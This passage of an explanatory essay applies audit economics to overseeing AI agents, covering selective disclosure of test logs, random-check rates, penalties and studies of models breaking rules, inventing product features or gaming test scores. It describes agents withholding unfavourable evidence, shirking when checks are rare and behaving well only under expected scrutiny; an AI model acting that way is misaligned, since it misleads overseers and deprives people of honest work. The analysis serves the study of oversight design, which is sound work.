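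The argument also fails if the evidence may not exist. Suppose 80 repairs out of 100 are sound, and the system saves a test log for half of all repairs, regardless of quality. The agent shows every log that proves a repair sound and withholds the others. The overseer then sees no log for 60 repairs, of which 40 are sound and 20 faulty. If the system saved a log for every repair, the agent's silence would always mean a fault, but here it means a fault only one time in three. An overseer can therefore learn more from silence by making sure that every run produces a log. The title of a CLS Blue Sky Blog post refers to another exception, in which the sender doesn't know what the audience wants. An agent might not mention a program's speed if it can't tell whether the overseer prefers speed or readable code.

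*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical company that shows investors audited accounts, an earnings forecast reviewed by its investment bankers, and an impressive demonstration of its technology. By the logic of unravelling, an investor should also consider what else the company could easily have shown.

### Random audits

When evidence is expensive, the overseer has to choose which reports to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this problem for a firm and an investor. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, unless someone pays for an audit. If the contract must fix in advance which claims lead to an audit, the best arrangement resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum when it does well and is audited only when it claims it can't pay.

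The auditor therefore checks the claim that a dishonest firm would be tempted to make. An AI agent that wants its work accepted would be tempted to say the work is done, so an overseer can usually accept an admission of failure without a check and spend the time checking claims of success.

Townsend also showed that auditing at random can be better than always auditing the same claims, because the threat of an audit can keep the firm honest at a lower cost. Suppose an agent gains 2 units from shirking on a job and loses 20 if the overseer finds out. The overseer checks a share $p$ of jobs, and a check detects shirking with probability $d$. Shirking no longer pays if

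$$p \times d \times 20 \ge 2.$$

With $d = 0.8$, the overseer needs to check one job in eight. At that rate the agent expects to lose as much as it gains, and any higher rate makes shirking a losing choice. A five-minute test would cost less than 40 seconds per job on average. The necessary share changes with the penalty and the quality of the check:

| Penalty | Check detects 80% of shirking | Check detects 30% |
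|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 jobs in 8 | Even checking every job is not enough |
| 20 | 1 job in 8 | 1 job in 3 |
| 40 | 1 job in 16 | 1 job in 6 |

Since a larger penalty allows fewer checks, the cheapest policy in theory combines an enormous penalty with almost no checking. Townsend noticed this for a firm that can be penalized without limit. Saig and colleagues found a similar problem with rewards, where a customer could promise the provider ever larger payments for passing an inspection and inspect ever more rarely. They consider this unrealistic and rule it out by either limiting the payments or not allowing the customer to commit to an inspection rate.

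Large penalties are also unfair when checks can be wrong. Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth. In *Disputes, debt, and equity*, Duncan and Nolan model audits that can be wrong and that firms can dispute. They find that the best contracts then tend to limit penalties and avoid random monitoring. The one-in-eight figure is based on the assumption that the overseer clears up every false alarm before imposing a penalty.

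Another difficulty is that successful deterrence removes the overseer's reason to check. If the agent stops shirking and there are no other faults, each test takes 5.5 minutes, including time spent on false alarms, and finds nothing. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes this problem and adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether someone is following a random audit policy. If the overseer stops checking, the agent can start shirking again.

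*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this kind between an AI "solver" and an AI "auditor". In the only equilibrium, each does its part only some of the time, at random. If we use the figures from the billing example and assume that only shirking causes faults, the agent would shirk on 11.3% of jobs, the rate at which the overseer does equally well whether or not it checks. The overseer would check one job in eight, the rate at which the agent does equally well whether or not it shirks.

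Doubling the penalty would then halve the number of checks but leave the rate of shirking at 11.3%. Cutting the time a check takes from five minutes to two would lower the rate of shirking to 5.2%. An overseer who can commit to a rate of checking avoids the problem. Committing is easier with software than with a tax office, because a program can pick jobs at random and test them whether or not anyone wants to check that day.

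### Whether agents respond to penalties

These audit calculations all assume that the agent weighs a possible penalty against what it would gain. A language model has no savings to lose, and it may not remember earlier penalties. Agarwal and colleagues define "incentive" more narrowly, saying that an agent has an incentive to do something if its training makes that behaviour more likely. Under this definition, a penalty works only if it changes the model's training. They adjusted the rewards of a small coding model and its auditor during training, and reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. An overseer who buys access to a finished model usually can't adjust its training rewards.

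Telling an agent about a penalty can even make it less likely to follow a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on recommending a supplier of printer toner. The rules required an environmentally certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. When the instructions said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. When they said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it complied every time.

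A simple deterrence model explains the difference between the two fines, but not why Gemini complied perfectly with no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of day-care centres where parents came late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because parents saw the fine as a price. Five of the 12 models complied fully both without a penalty and with the small one, so an overseer can't assume that any particular agent will react like Gemini. Because the company would have paid the fine, the experiment shows how models weigh their employer's risks, but not whether they respond to penalties of their own.

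*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties that fell on an agent's simulated business. Language models wrote product listings for competing shops and often invented attractive features. Invented features led to complaints, which lowered a shop's rating and future sales. This penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest when a drop in the rating also triggered a short note asking them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

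The experiment also measured the harm from false alarms. Satisfied customers sometimes complained by mistake, and when every complaint brought a penalty, honest shops kept only 91% of their sales. When the penalty applied only to complaints above the normal background level, they kept all their sales.

Even if agents do respond, more checking may have side effects that a model of one overseer leaves out. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from useful work to raising a test score. If all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. Spending more on verification therefore doesn't always make people better off, although moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can.

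### Random checks without deterrence

If an agent ignores penalties, checking one job in eight has no particular advantage. In the billing example, that rate would catch only 10% of the faulty repairs. Each test would still save 4.2 minutes on average, so an overseer with enough time should test every repair. If $d$ were 0.3, testing to catch faults would not save time on any repair.

Random checks can still be worthwhile because they measure the fault rate. The test in the billing example flags 80% of faulty repairs and 5% of sound ones. If it flags 40 out of 200 randomly chosen repairs, or 20%, the estimated fault rate is

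$$q = \frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 20\%,$$

with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Even the low end, 13%, is above the 11.3% at which the test breaks even, so the overseer can justify testing the rest. A sample of suspicious-looking repairs would probably give too high an estimate. The agent must also be unable to tell which jobs the overseer will check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits partly because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The estimate also depends on knowing $d$, which the overseer can measure by planting faults, although real faults may be harder to find.

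Even if agents don't fear a penalty, an overseer who knows the fault rate can switch to a better agent, restrict a poor one to easier jobs or send the failures to the agent's developer for use in training.

Repeated random checks are also good at finding lasting faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one year, and

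$$1 - (1 - 0.32)^3 \approx 69\%$$

over three. An agent that always mishandles refunds is like a control that stays deficient, and it may handle hundreds of refunds in a week, so the overseer could find the fault within days. But the calculation treats each inspection as a fresh chance to detect the problem. If the test never includes a refund, repeating it won't help.
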